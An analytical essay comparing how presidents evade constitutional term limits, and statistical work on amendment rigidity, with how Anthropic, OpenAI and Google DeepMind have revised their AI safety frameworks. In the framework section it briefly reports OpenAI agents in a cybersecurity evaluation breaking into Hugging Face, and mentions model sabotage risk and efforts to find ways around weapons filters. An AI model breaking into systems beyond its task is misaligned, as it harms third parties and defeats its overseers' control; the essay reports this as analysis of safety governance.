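Courts in Honduras, Nicaragua and Bolivia removed presidential term limits, which Landau and Dixon would call abusive judicial review. All three courts used human rights law in their rulings.

Nicaragua's constitution barred immediate re-election and allowed two terms in total. President Daniel Ortega and more than 100 mayors challenged these limits, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled for them. It held that constitutional values outrank specific rules, and that the limits violated equality because they applied to presidents and not to legislators. It also ranked the original 1987 constitution above later amendments, including the one legislators passed in 1995 to add the limits. Ortega won again in 2011, and a 2014 amendment removed term limits from the constitution.

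Honduras had one of the strictest limits in the world. Its 1982 constitution allowed a single four-year term, made that rule unamendable and barred from public office anyone who advocated changing it. In 2009 soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya on suspicion of wanting to extend his time in power. Six years later a former president and 15 members of Congress asked the Supreme Court to strike the limit down.

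The court agreed. It reasoned that Honduras had accepted human rights treaties before adopting the constitution, so the drafters had to respect the rights in them, including political participation. A restriction on those rights had to meet a pressing social need and be proportionate to it. The court found no evidence of such a need and thought the rule was disproportionate after ten successful elections. President Juan Orlando Hernández then won a second term in 2017.

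The unamendable clause ruled out changing term limits by amendment, but it did not stop judges from declaring the clause invalid. It may have made a lawsuit more attractive, since amendment was no longer an option.

In Bolivia, Morales narrowly lost a 2016 referendum on whether he could run again, then turned to the constitutional tribunal. Bolivians elect the tribunal's judges, but only from candidates approved by two-thirds of the legislature, which Morales's party dominated. In 2017 the tribunal held that human rights treaties took precedence over the term limit. It added that the constitution's drafters had wanted unlimited re-election and had accepted a limit only as a compromise, although the limit appeared in four separate articles.

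A court could use this argument to discard almost any entrenched rule, because constitutions are full of compromises. Opponents often accept a constitution only because it contains the limits they asked for. If a court can discard a limit because the other side never really wanted it, those opponents lose the protection they bargained for.

Courts outside the country are harder for a president to control. In Guyana, where a private citizen sued on behalf of a former president, the Caribbean Court of Justice upheld the limit in 2018 after a domestic court had ruled against it. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights rejected the argument that presidents have a human right to indefinite re-election. Bolivia's tribunal, which had accepted this argument, abandoned it in 2023. By then Ortega and Hernández had benefited from it.

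### Why success rates do not rank the routes

Presidents choose the route that suits them, so the table doesn't show that going to court is easier than amending the constitution. Those who control a court are likely to use it, while those with large legislative majorities try to amend. Presidents who expect to fail mostly don't try, so they don't appear among the failures.

All 16 attempts to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 attempts to add one term failed. This is surprising, because an extra term is a smaller request. Versteeg and colleagues think the strongest presidents ask for abolition and weaker ones settle for an extra term. The perfect record for abolition also depends on how they classified presidents who changed their request. Muluzi's first bill would have abolished Malawi's limit but failed, so he must appear in the data under his second bill.

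Selection can make a stronger term limit look less effective, because the limit mostly deters presidents who are less likely to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 presidents try to amend a weakly protected limit and 12 succeed. If a harder amendment rule deters 12 of the 20, mostly the weaker ones, and six of the remaining eight succeed, the success rate rises from 60 to 75 percent even though the number of evasions falls from 12 to six.

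Individual cases suggest how easily presidents can switch routes. Morales went to court after losing a referendum. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa lacked the votes to amend the constitution, so he called a constituent assembly instead. Uribe could have tried the same after his court defeat, but he left office. A constituent assembly is risky because the president may not control what it writes. Zimbabwe's Robert Mugabe agreed to a new constitution and ended up with the country's first presidential term limits.

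*Protecting presidential term limits from aspiring autocrats* (2026) compares cases where limits survived with cases where they fell, to find which institutions matter most. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, which compares combinations of conditions across cases. This suits the problem better than ranking the strategies, because an amendment rule may protect a limit only when there is also an independent court or a strong opposition.

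### El Salvador and Zimbabwe

Presidents have combined routes in recent cases too. El Salvador's constitution banned immediate re-election and made the principle of alternation in the presidency unamendable. In May 2021 the party of President Nayib Bukele used its new legislative majority to replace the judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Four months later the new judges ruled that he could run again, and he won a second term in February 2024.

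Any constitutional amendment still needed the approval of two successive legislatures. The outgoing legislature voted to change this rule in April 2024, days before its term ended, and the next one ratified the change in January 2025, so a three-fourths vote in a single legislature was now enough. On 31 July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits by 57 votes to three.

El Salvador's constitution had combined a supermajority, an intervening election and an unamendable clause. The intervening election was meant to let voters judge a proposed change, but the outgoing legislature first approved the change after the election, so the safeguard delayed the government by nine months without giving voters a say. A rule requiring the first vote well before an election would have been stronger. It might not have changed the result, because Bukele was extremely popular and faced little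 of the resistance that stopped presidents elsewhere.

Zimbabwe's 2013 constitution is designed to remove the incumbent's motive for extending term limits. It allows a president two five-year terms. If parliament extends how long a person may hold an office, the extension does not apply to anyone who has already held it, and changing this safeguard requires a referendum. In October 2025 the ruling party, ZANU-PF, nonetheless resolved to keep President Emmerson Mnangagwa in power until 2030, two years after his second term was due to end. In February 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to lengthen presidential terms from five years to seven.

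The government argued that the bill did not need a referendum because it did not change the two-term limit. This is a poor reading of the safeguard, which covers any provision that limits how long someone may hold a public office. As in Honduras, the case shows that even a well-drafted safeguard depends on who interprets it. The design is still good, because a president who cannot benefit from an extension has much less reason to seek it, and one who claims the benefit anyway has to defend an obvious act of self-interest.

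### Evasion that repeats

A president who evades a term limit once may find the next attempt easier. In *Term-limit evasions and the non-compliance cycle*, Elkins (2021) argues that disobeying a constitution makes it less stable, and that this instability encourages more disobedience. Revising or replacing the constitution to get past a term limit speeds up the cycle.

Tajikistan is a plausible example. The settlement that ended its civil war limited the president to one seven-year term, partly to give the opposition a chance at the office. A referendum in 2003 allowed President Emomali Rahmon two more terms, and another in 2016 removed his limit. Each change made the settlement less credible to the people who had disarmed in return for it.

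But repeated evasion does not prove that the first evasion caused the second. A country with weak courts and a divided opposition is likely to see both, and a president who wants to rule for life will keep trying whatever happened last time. Better evidence would come from comparing countries where an attempt narrowly succeeded with similar countries where one narrowly failed, and checking which group more often kept its term limits afterwards.

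Evading a term limit also doesn't always start a lasting cycle. After Tandja's fall in 2010, Niger adopted a constitution that restored the two-term limit and again made it unamendable. President Mahamadou Issoufou respected the limit and left office in 2021. Two years later, soldiers overthrew his elected successor.

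## Statistical studies: whether harder amendment rules reduce constitutional change

The count of term-limit evasions does not compare countries with easy and hard amendment rules, but other researchers have made that comparison for whole constitutions. They score how hard each constitution is to amend and check whether the harder ones are amended less often. Their results conflict. Ginsburg and Melton (2015), in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?*, concluded that a country's amendment habits predict constitutional change better than its rules do. Tsebelis (2021), in *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*, found that strict rules do reduce amendments in democracies, and he defended that view at greater length in his book *Changing the Rules* (2025).

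### Scoring how hard a constitution is to amend

Researchers disagree about how to measure the difficulty of amending a constitution. Arend Lijphart sorted countries into four groups by the size of the majority they require. Anckar and Karvonen looked mainly at who has to agree. La Porta and colleagues gave points for separate requirements, such as a referendum or approval by two successive legislatures. When Ginsburg and Melton compared the existing scores, only three pairs had a correlation above 0.5 (1 would mean perfect agreement), and one pair had a negative correlation.

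One reason is that drafters treat large majorities and extra approvals as substitutes. Among the democracies Tsebelis studied, 89 percent of those where one body decides require at least a two-thirds vote, compared with 52 percent of those that involve three bodies. Bulgaria requires a three-fourths vote in a single chamber, while Ireland requires simple majorities in both chambers and then in a referendum. A researcher who scores the size of the majority will rank Bulgaria's constitution as harder to amend, while one who counts approvals will rank Ireland's as harder.

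Some scholars avoid the problem by using the amendment rate itself as all or part of their measure of difficulty. This captures political obstacles that the constitution's text does not mention, but it can't be used to test whether strict rules reduce amendments, because it defines rigid constitutions as those that politicians rarely amend.

### Amendment culture

Ginsburg and Melton analysed 790 current and past constitutions to test whether the required majority, the number of bodies that must approve an amendment and several other features affected constitutional change. In a passage that Tsebelis quotes, they reported that these institutional variables were "never statistically significant", meaning that they could not distinguish the effect of the rules from chance. Larger required majorities were even associated with slightly more amendments.

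Their alternative explanation is amendment culture, meaning shared attitudes about whether amendment is desirable, whatever the issue. In Britain, the usual example, Parliament can change constitutional arrangements by ordinary statute, but political restraint has kept many of them stable. In *The Determinants of Constitutional Amendability*, Contiades and Fotiadou (2016) agree that context matters but doubt that a single number can capture it.

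Ginsburg and Melton had no survey of these attitudes, so they used the amendment rate under the country's previous constitution as a substitute. It strongly predicted the rate under the current one. But a low past rate can also result from a strict amendment rule. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* points out that the United States scores zero for amendment culture because Americans never amended their first constitution, the Articles of Confederation. The Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, and single states blocked proposals to let Congress collect import duties, so the zero reflects the rule at least as much as Americans' attitudes.

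Tsebelis makes this objection more generally in *Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments*, a chapter of his book. He compared current constitutions with the ones they replaced and found that most countries kept equally strict amendment rules. Hungary, for example, required two-thirds of a single chamber both before and after Fidesz replaced the constitution. If such a country amends both constitutions at a similar rate, the cause could be its culture or its unchanged rule.

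Tsebelis's statistical objection is that including the past amendment rate in the analysis can hide the effect of the rules. He invented data in which three hurdles had known effects on the amendment rate. When he included the past rate, the analysis overstated that rate's importance and, with 100 cases, detected none of the hurdles' effects. This shows that the method can mislead, but not that it misled Ginsburg and Melton. Tsebelis also made the hurdles' effects small compared with the random variation in his data, so an analysis of 100 cases might have missed them even without the past rate.

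He is less convincing when he argues that past amendment rates have no logical bearing on present decisions, because politicians learn from their predecessors' successes and failures. Later US presidents, for example, learned from Roosevelt's failed court-packing plan.

### Tsebelis's measure of rigidity

Tsebelis combines majorities and veto players in a single score. He adds up the share of votes required from each elected body that must approve an amendment, and counts a referendum as 0.5. Greece requires a three-fifths vote in one parliament and a simple majority in another, with an election between them, so it scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.10.

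A second chamber raises the score only to the extent that its party composition differs from the first chamber's, since two identical chambers would presumably vote the same way. Germany requires two-thirds in both chambers, and Tsebelis calculates the difference between them as 0.281:

2/3 × (1 + 0.281) = 0.854

Minor hurdles, such as a quorum or a waiting period, add 0.01 each. Germany gets one of these additions because it measures the vote as a share of total membership, which brings it to 0.864. By the same method, Bulgaria comes to about 0.75 and Ireland to at least 1.0. Hungary comes to about 0.67, well below the average of 0.88, which supports the view that its two-thirds rule was a weak test of entrenchment.

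The score leaves out some of the devices that matter most for backsliding. Tsebelis ignores special procedures for particular articles, so the score counts neither South Africa's three-fourths requirement for amending its founding principles nor unamendable clauses. A waiting period adds 0.01 whether it lasts a week or a year. An intervening election followed by a second vote can add as much as a referendum, although voters may not be thinking about the constitution. Contiades and Fotiadou say this happens in Greece, where people vote out of party loyalty and the real obstacle to amendment is distrust between the parties.

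### What Tsebelis found

The 2021 article covers 94 countries that a standard index rated as democracies in 2013. The average country amended its constitution in 28 percent of its democratic years, or about once every 3.6 years. An increase in rigidity of one standard deviation (0.27 points) was associated with a fall of about six percentage points in that rate, which would mean an amendment about every 4.5 years. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is modest. Rigidity accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in amendment rates, so culture, party politics and other factors could explain much of the rest.

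Tsebelis expected strict rules to make amendments rare, but he didn't expect flexible rules to make them common. A country whose politicians are content with the constitution, or can't agree on how to change it, may leave it alone even if amendment is easy. Amendment rates should therefore be uniformly low among rigid constitutions and vary widely among flexible ones, which is roughly the pattern he found.

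He describes the pattern inconsistently. In the summary of his book, strict rules are a necessary condition for rare and minor amendments, which would mean that amendments are never rare without them. That contradicts his own argument, under which flexible constitutions can also go unamended. The wording in the article's conclusion is better. There, rigidity is "sufficient but not necessary" for a low amendment rate, which correctly infers few amendments from rigidity and not the reverse, although "sufficient" is too strong for a statistical tendency.

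He also asked country experts to rate how important each amendment was, because simply counting amendments gives a technical correction the same weight as the abolition of term limits. He rated the amendments himself for countries where no expert replied. The statistical evidence that rigidity matters was stronger for important amendments than for all amendments. This is encouraging for supporters of entrenchment, who care mostly about preventing important changes.

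But stronger evidence of an effect doesn't mean the effect is larger. For the important amendments, rigidity predicted how much the rates varied between countries better than it predicted their average. This may be partly automatic, because a rate can't fall below zero, so countries that rarely adopt important amendments will have similar rates whether or not rigidity is the reason.

### Whether civic ties change the effect of the rules

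Blake and colleagues (2023) measured social conditions directly, using survey data on political trust, group membership and civic activism, instead of inferring them from past amendments. They call these conditions together social capital. Amending a constitution takes a lot of negotiation, which they expected to be easier where people trust institutions and are used to organising. On their account, strong civic ties can offset a strict amendment rule.

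A comparison of 57 countries found some evidence that amendments are more frequent where social capital is higher, though the evidence was fairly weak by the usual statistical standards. The same study also followed countries over time and found more amendments in periods of higher social capital. Tsebelis considers this second analysis productive because it holds each country's institutions constant. However, a political crisis or a new governing party could still affect both civic activity and the demand for amendments.

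Tsebelis objects that Blake and colleagues did not test whether civic ties weaken the rules' effect. Suppose that a referendum requirement cuts the amendment rate by ten percentage points everywhere, and strong civic ties raise it by five. Both then matter, but the rule is just as effective where ties are strong as where they are weak. To show that ties weaken the rule, researchers would have to find that the referendum requirement cuts the rate by, say, 15 points where ties are weak and only five where they are strong. When he reanalysed the data with his own rigidity score included, only civic activism still mattered, mostly because of one survey question about signing petitions.

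The idea remains plausible, but civic ties could also help block amendments. In Malawi, churches and student groups helped defeat an amendment that would have kept the president in power. If strong civic ties help useful reforms pass and harmful ones fail, a count of all amendments will show little of their value.

### Which countries the studies leave out

The studies may disagree partly because they cover different countries. Ginsburg and Melton included dictatorships, where a ruler can often meet any threshold or ignore it. Amendment rules could matter in democracies and still appear to have no effect in a sample that includes both kinds of government.

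Tsebelis limits his study to democracies because he thinks a rule can explain behaviour only where governments respect the constitution. That is reasonable for his question, but legal backsliding concerns governments that are ceasing to respect the constitution. He drops the years after a country's democracy rating falls below his cut-off, so his data can omit the worst failures of entrenchment. Hungary is in his sample because it still counted as a democracy in 2013. But he includes only constitutions in force that year, which leaves out the dozen or so amendments Fidesz made to the old constitution before replacing it.

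Ginsburg and Melton's result would be more persuasive if it held in democracies alone and without the past amendment rate in the analysis. Tsebelis's main comparison is limited because countries did not adopt their rules at random. Drafters in a divided country may choose a strict rule, and the same divisions may then prevent amendments. Comparing the same countries before and after they change their amendment rules would help. Three countries in his sample changed their rules, including Turkey and Taiwan, but he used only the years after the change.

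### What the number of amendments cannot show

Even if Tsebelis is right, he has shown only that strict amendment rules protect a constitution's text. A government can keep or abandon a commitment whether or not it changes the wording.

| | Commitment kept | Commitment lost |
|---|---|---|
| Text changed | United States, 1951: an amendment turns the two-term custom for presidents into law | Hungary, 2010–2013: Fidesz replaces the constitution and removes checks on its power |
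| Text unchanged | Colombia, 2010: Uribe leaves office after the court blocks a third term | Poland, 2015–2023: PiS captures the Constitutional Tribunal without an amendment |

The amendment rate distinguishes Hungary from Poland, but not Poland from Colombia. It also counts the American amendment, which strengthened a limit on power, the same way as Hungary's changes, which weakened several limits.

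This matters for judging a stricter rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 governments want to escape a constitutional limit.

| Situation | Amend the text | Bypass it | Give up | Limit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy amendment rule | 12 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Strict rule, bypass difficult | 4 | 3 | 13 | 7 |
| Strict rule, bypass easy | 4 | 10 | 6 | 14 |

The strict rule cuts amendments from 12 to four in both cases. It halves the number of limits lost if bypassing the text is difficult, but prevents no losses if bypassing is easy. Tsebelis's finding fits both cases. According to Contiades and Fotiadou, it is far from clear whether difficult amendment rules lead to more informal change, so nobody can assume that governments unable to amend the text will bypass it instead.

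There is some evidence on whether countries replace the whole constitution when amending it is hard. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, found that constitutions that are easier to amend generally last longer, except when they are extremely flexible. But the book's measure of flexibility relied partly on how often countries amended their constitutions, so the finding does not isolate the effect of the rules. The finding fits Landau and Dixon's warning that blocking amendments may encourage replacement. Of the nine constitutions in Tsebelis's sample that have lasted more than a century, six have low rigidity and three have high rigidity. This weakly supports the same conclusion, but nine long-lasting constitutions provide little evidence about those that did not last.

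Strict amendment rules can also protect commitments indirectly, by making it harder for a government to overrule a court. Tsebelis cites a study of Italy by Santoni and Zucchini, who found that the Constitutional Court challenged laws more often between 1956 and 1992 when the parties needed for an amendment were further apart politically. Fidesz could amend Hungary's constitution to overrule its court, but PiS could not do the same in Poland. Once a government has captured a court, however, strict rules also make it harder for a later majority to overrule the captured judges.

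A better test would measure whether governments obey their constitutions. *The Comparative Constitutional Compliance Database* (Gutmann, Metelska-Szaniawska and Voigt, 2024) attempts to do this for 175 countries between 1900 and 2020 by comparing the promises in each constitution, on matters such as political rights and the rule of law, with how the government behaves. Researchers could combine these data with Tsebelis's rigidity scores to see whether strict amendment rules go with better compliance or only with fewer amendments. They would need to account for changes in the promises, since a government can improve its compliance score by deleting a promise it was already breaking.

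Gutmann and colleagues find that democracies comply with their constitutions more than dictatorships do, and that compliance is higher where the constitution allows a leader who violates it to be dismissed. Countries with law-abiding politicians may be more willing to adopt such a provision, so the provision may not be the cause of the higher compliance. But it penalises leaders who break the constitution without amending it, a problem that a stricter amendment rule doesn't address.

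## Company documents: how AI developers have revised their safety commitments

AI developers have published so few versions of their safety frameworks that an observer can compare them line by line, whereas studies that count constitutional amendments cover too many texts for anyone to check what each change did. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has an unusually full public record, with nine logged versions. The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

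### Who can change Anthropic's policy

Under Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and log what changed.

Requiring board approval mildly entrenches the policy, because management can't change it alone. The Trust elects some of the directors, but the Trust itself only advises on amendments. It can veto some other decisions under the policy. For example, it must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a risky model largely on the ground that rivals create the danger anyway. But the board could amend the policy to remove that veto, and would only have to consult the Trust first. Hungary's four-fifths rule was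 similarly weak, because a smaller majority could repeal it.

Revisions of this policy therefore show what happens to a commitment that its author can change fairly easily. They don't show that strong entrenchment fails, because the company never needed an outsider's consent to change the policy. The same is true of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own frameworks. The revisions are still useful evidence of the pressure a stronger rule would have to withstand and of which promises a company gives up first.

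### The pause commitment and Version 3.0

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally tied dangerous capabilities to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes security against theft of the model's weights (the files that contain the trained model) and filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the 2023 text, in which Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models or hold back their release if it could not meet the required level.

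The commitment always had an exception, which GovAI traced through the versions. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. If a competitor passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that doing so would add little to the risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

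Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026.

| Issue | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Don't train or deploy the model | No general duty to pause |
| Competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival is less careful | Anthropic will adopt stronger safeguards if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
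| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required |
| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to an acceptable level | Anthropic pursues its published safety goals, and the explanation becomes an industry recommendation |
| Reporting | Separate reports on capabilities and safeguards | An overall risk report every three to six months |

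GovAI found that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic did weaken its promise of stronger safeguards later. Keeping the existing safeguards limits the damage, but the policy existed mainly to secure safeguards for models that nobody had built yet.

The new treatment of competitors also changes what Anthropic must do when it doesn't know what its rivals are doing. Under the old exception, it could lower its safeguards only if it had grounds to believe that a rival was being careless, so without that information it had to keep them in place. Under the new rule, it must delay a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that it leads, or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained the risk. Without such evidence it can proceed, and Anthropic admits in Version 3.4 that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition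 holds.

In return, Anthropic promised more openness. Its risk reports cover some models it uses only internally and must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as public targets, not hard commitments.

Anthropic met one of the Roadmap's goals on October 6, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around the filters on chemical and biological weapons that would match everything outsiders found through the company's reward programme. The archive keeps the original wording of past goals, so outsiders can check whether Anthropic has quietly made one easier. But GovAI likens the process to Anthropic grading its own homework, since the company both sets the goals and judges whether it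 has met them.

### Anthropic's reasons

In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic credited the old policy with pushing its teams to build the ASL-3 filters and with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. But the policy's thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than Anthropic expected. By 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from those tests that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results came in.

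Anthropic also argued that it could not build the most demanding safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic added that governments had been slower to regulate than it had hoped, and that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

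Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Constitutional law involves a similar choice between amending a rule and reinterpreting it. Anthropic amended its policy, which was the more visible option and let critics see at once what had been lost.

GovAI also argues that removing the requirement to stop work when a model crosses a threshold could make a company's risk assessments more honest, because the requirement gives staff a reason to conclude that no model has crossed the threshold.

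Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on Version 3.0, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. He says he always expected the original to go through major changes. In his view, nobody can yet specify in advance when a pause would be wise, so a firm commitment could force a company into a serious mistake. He began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. He would like the revision process to have some friction, but less than he encountered with this one.

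Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Anthropic could have learned that the thresholds were vague only by using them. But the pause commitment was supposed to withstand competition, and rivals already existed in 2023. The need for collective action also doesn't explain why Anthropic kept so few firm commitments. GovAI suggests that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals or required board approval before deploying especially capable models, neither of which depends on what competitors do.

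### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the pause commitment as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to act otherwise. He points to an exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy.

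After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy drew clear lines, not that Anthropic would never move them. His original comment can be read that way, but few people would be reassured by a clear line if they expected the company to move it when it became inconvenient.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn. But his colleague Drake Thomas conceded that the early policy and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they proved to be, and that this reflected poor judgement, including his own. His admission suggests that people who took the commitments as firm were not simply careless readers.

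The best evidence in Anthropic's favor is that the old commitment already had an exception for careless competitors. GovAI was less troubled than other critics, partly because this exception had always made the commitment conditional and partly because GovAI had never expected a pause. Zvi replies that the old exception let Anthropic follow a rival past a danger threshold, whereas Version 3.0 lets Anthropic cross it first.

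Much of the anger was about what Anthropic had gained from the stronger impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety and promote voluntary rules when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, but disputed the charge about voluntary rules, saying they were meant to give legislators something to copy.

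Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon a policy he considers unworkable, but that it should be held accountable for having published it. These positions are consistent, because breaking a promise can reduce trust in whoever made it even when keeping it would be unwise.

Karnofsky is right that the text of Anthropic's policy always allowed revision. But much of the policy's protection came from the expectation that Anthropic would be too embarrassed to weaken it, a form of the conventional entrenchment that Perry distinguishes from legal entrenchment. Anthropic followed the amendment procedure, but it weakened the policy despite that expectation. Zvi now treats anything the company calls a commitment as a statement of intent, so its next promise will have less of this protection.

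### A threshold that moved four times

The revisions continued after version 3.0. The threshold for AI that automates AI research changed in four of the versions published from March 2025 onwards.

In March 2025 Anthropic split the AI research threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could do the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the lower level and defined the higher one as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

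The July version also excluded the case where AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress. Suppose, as an invented example, that AI capabilities used to improve by 100 points a year and would now improve by only 50 without AI tools, but the tools keep the rate at 100. The tools have doubled what the rate would otherwise be, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than it used to be. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should detect progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating.

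Each clarification is defensible, but a company could also keep narrowing a threshold to avoid meeting it. On November 10, 2026, however, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026). It based this on the progress it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The filing counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was narrowing the threshold to avoid it.

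GovAI's argument about incentives predicts this kind of candour. Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold after reducing the consequences of meeting it. A critic can accept the same explanation and draw the less flattering conclusion that the company admitted the danger once doing so carried lighter consequences.

A gap in the wording may make the consequences lighter still. The duties to delay development and to obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report apply to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. In a safety assessment published the day before the filing, Anthropic judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the threshold, though it called this uncertain. Zinner notes that the filing and the assessment can both be true, since the filing concerns the company's rate of progress and the assessment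 concerns a single model. Anthropic could therefore meet its own threshold without having a model that triggers those duties.

Other recent changes have strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In July Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose when it removes material from the public version of a risk report. The same revision ended the right of all staff with regular clearance to see the complete reports. Anthropic now only has to show them to 200 employees, and the rest receive a lightly redacted version. A growing company has good reasons to restrict sensitive information, but the policy relies on employees to object if the public version hides too much, and fewer of them can now compare it with the complete report.

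### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Like Anthropic, OpenAI made its safeguards depend on what competitors do. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version reorganised these levels and stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk. It also added a clause allowing OpenAI to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

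To use the clause, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has done this, publicly acknowledge the change and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition stops two companies from undercutting each other without limit, but the least careful developer may still set a low standard for the others. Suppose three developers' safeguards score 9, 7 and 3 on an invented scale. If the first two have such a clause and meet the other conditions, both could drop to just above 3.

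An accident can also create pressure to strengthen safety commitments. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios reported the following month that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In the revision, Google presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted them too. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later. Google's third version, in September 2025, extended the framework to models that could manipulate people on a large scale, so Google was assessing more risks while keeping its response to them conditional.

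All three companies have therefore reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less. GovAI feared that Anthropic's rewrite would become an excuse for other companies, but OpenAI and Google had added their conditions before it. The similarity of the three companies' conditions suggests that competition between them, more than any one company's character, makes unconditional promises hard to keep.

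### Telling erosion from learning

A company that has learned something should be able to change its policy, and one that wants to escape a commitment will usually claim to have learned something. States pose the same difficulty, since each step of legal backsliding can look like a reform. Five questions help to tell the two apart in a company:

1. *Timing:* Did the change come just before a release that the old text would have delayed?
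2. *Direction:* Which duties became lighter, and could they have stopped a release?
3. *Notice:* Could outsiders see and criticise the change before it took effect?
4. *Reasons:* Did the company give specific reasons that others can check, and did it know them when it made the promise?
5. *Approval:* Did anyone have to agree who did not stand to gain from a faster release?

The timing of a revision is the easiest evidence to check, but it is also easy to overrate. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees trying to steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The timing looks suspicious, but a company also learns what a standard requires when it first has to meet it. Anthropic said the danger came mainly from large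 numbers of users getting around the filters, and that a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that danger. An observer can assess this claim without knowing the company's motives.

Version 3.0 is a more important case, and the evidence on its timing is mixed. It came two weeks after Anthropic hesitantly judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for automating AI research. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risk that models might pursue harmful goals of their own. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the obligation.

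However, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 along with that determination, so it had already done much of the work. Thomas also says staff were discussing a policy like Version 3.0 as early as January 2025. Anthropic evidently did not write the new policy to get one model released, although it could still choose when to adopt it.

The direction of the change is stronger evidence of erosion. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added reporting duties, but it dropped the duty that could have stopped a model. A report can embarrass a company into acting, and the Trust's veto over some risk reports might occasionally delay a decision, but neither replaces a general rule against proceeding without adequate safeguards. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without ever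 setting off an alarm.

Anthropic announced the policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no formal opportunity to object. Only employees and a few people consulted privately could use the year of preparation to raise objections. Still, Zvi credits Anthropic with admitting that it would not keep the commitment, rather than waiting until it had to break it. A company that wanted to hide the change would have waited, or lowered its safeguards under the old exception.

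Anthropic gave detailed and unusually self-critical reasons, and its account of the vague thresholds suggests that it had learned from experience. But the vagueness is a stronger reason to rewrite the thresholds than to remove the pause. Karnofsky answers that nobody can yet write a threshold good enough to justify an automatic pause. If he is right, Anthropic could not have written a better version of the old commitment and had to choose between a bad rule and no rule.

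Board approval is the weakest evidence that a revision was made in good faith. Zvi reports that the board approved the changes only shortly before publication. The same directors would also have had to approve a revision made in bad faith, so their approval doesn't show which kind this was. Approval from someone with no stake in the release schedule would be better evidence.

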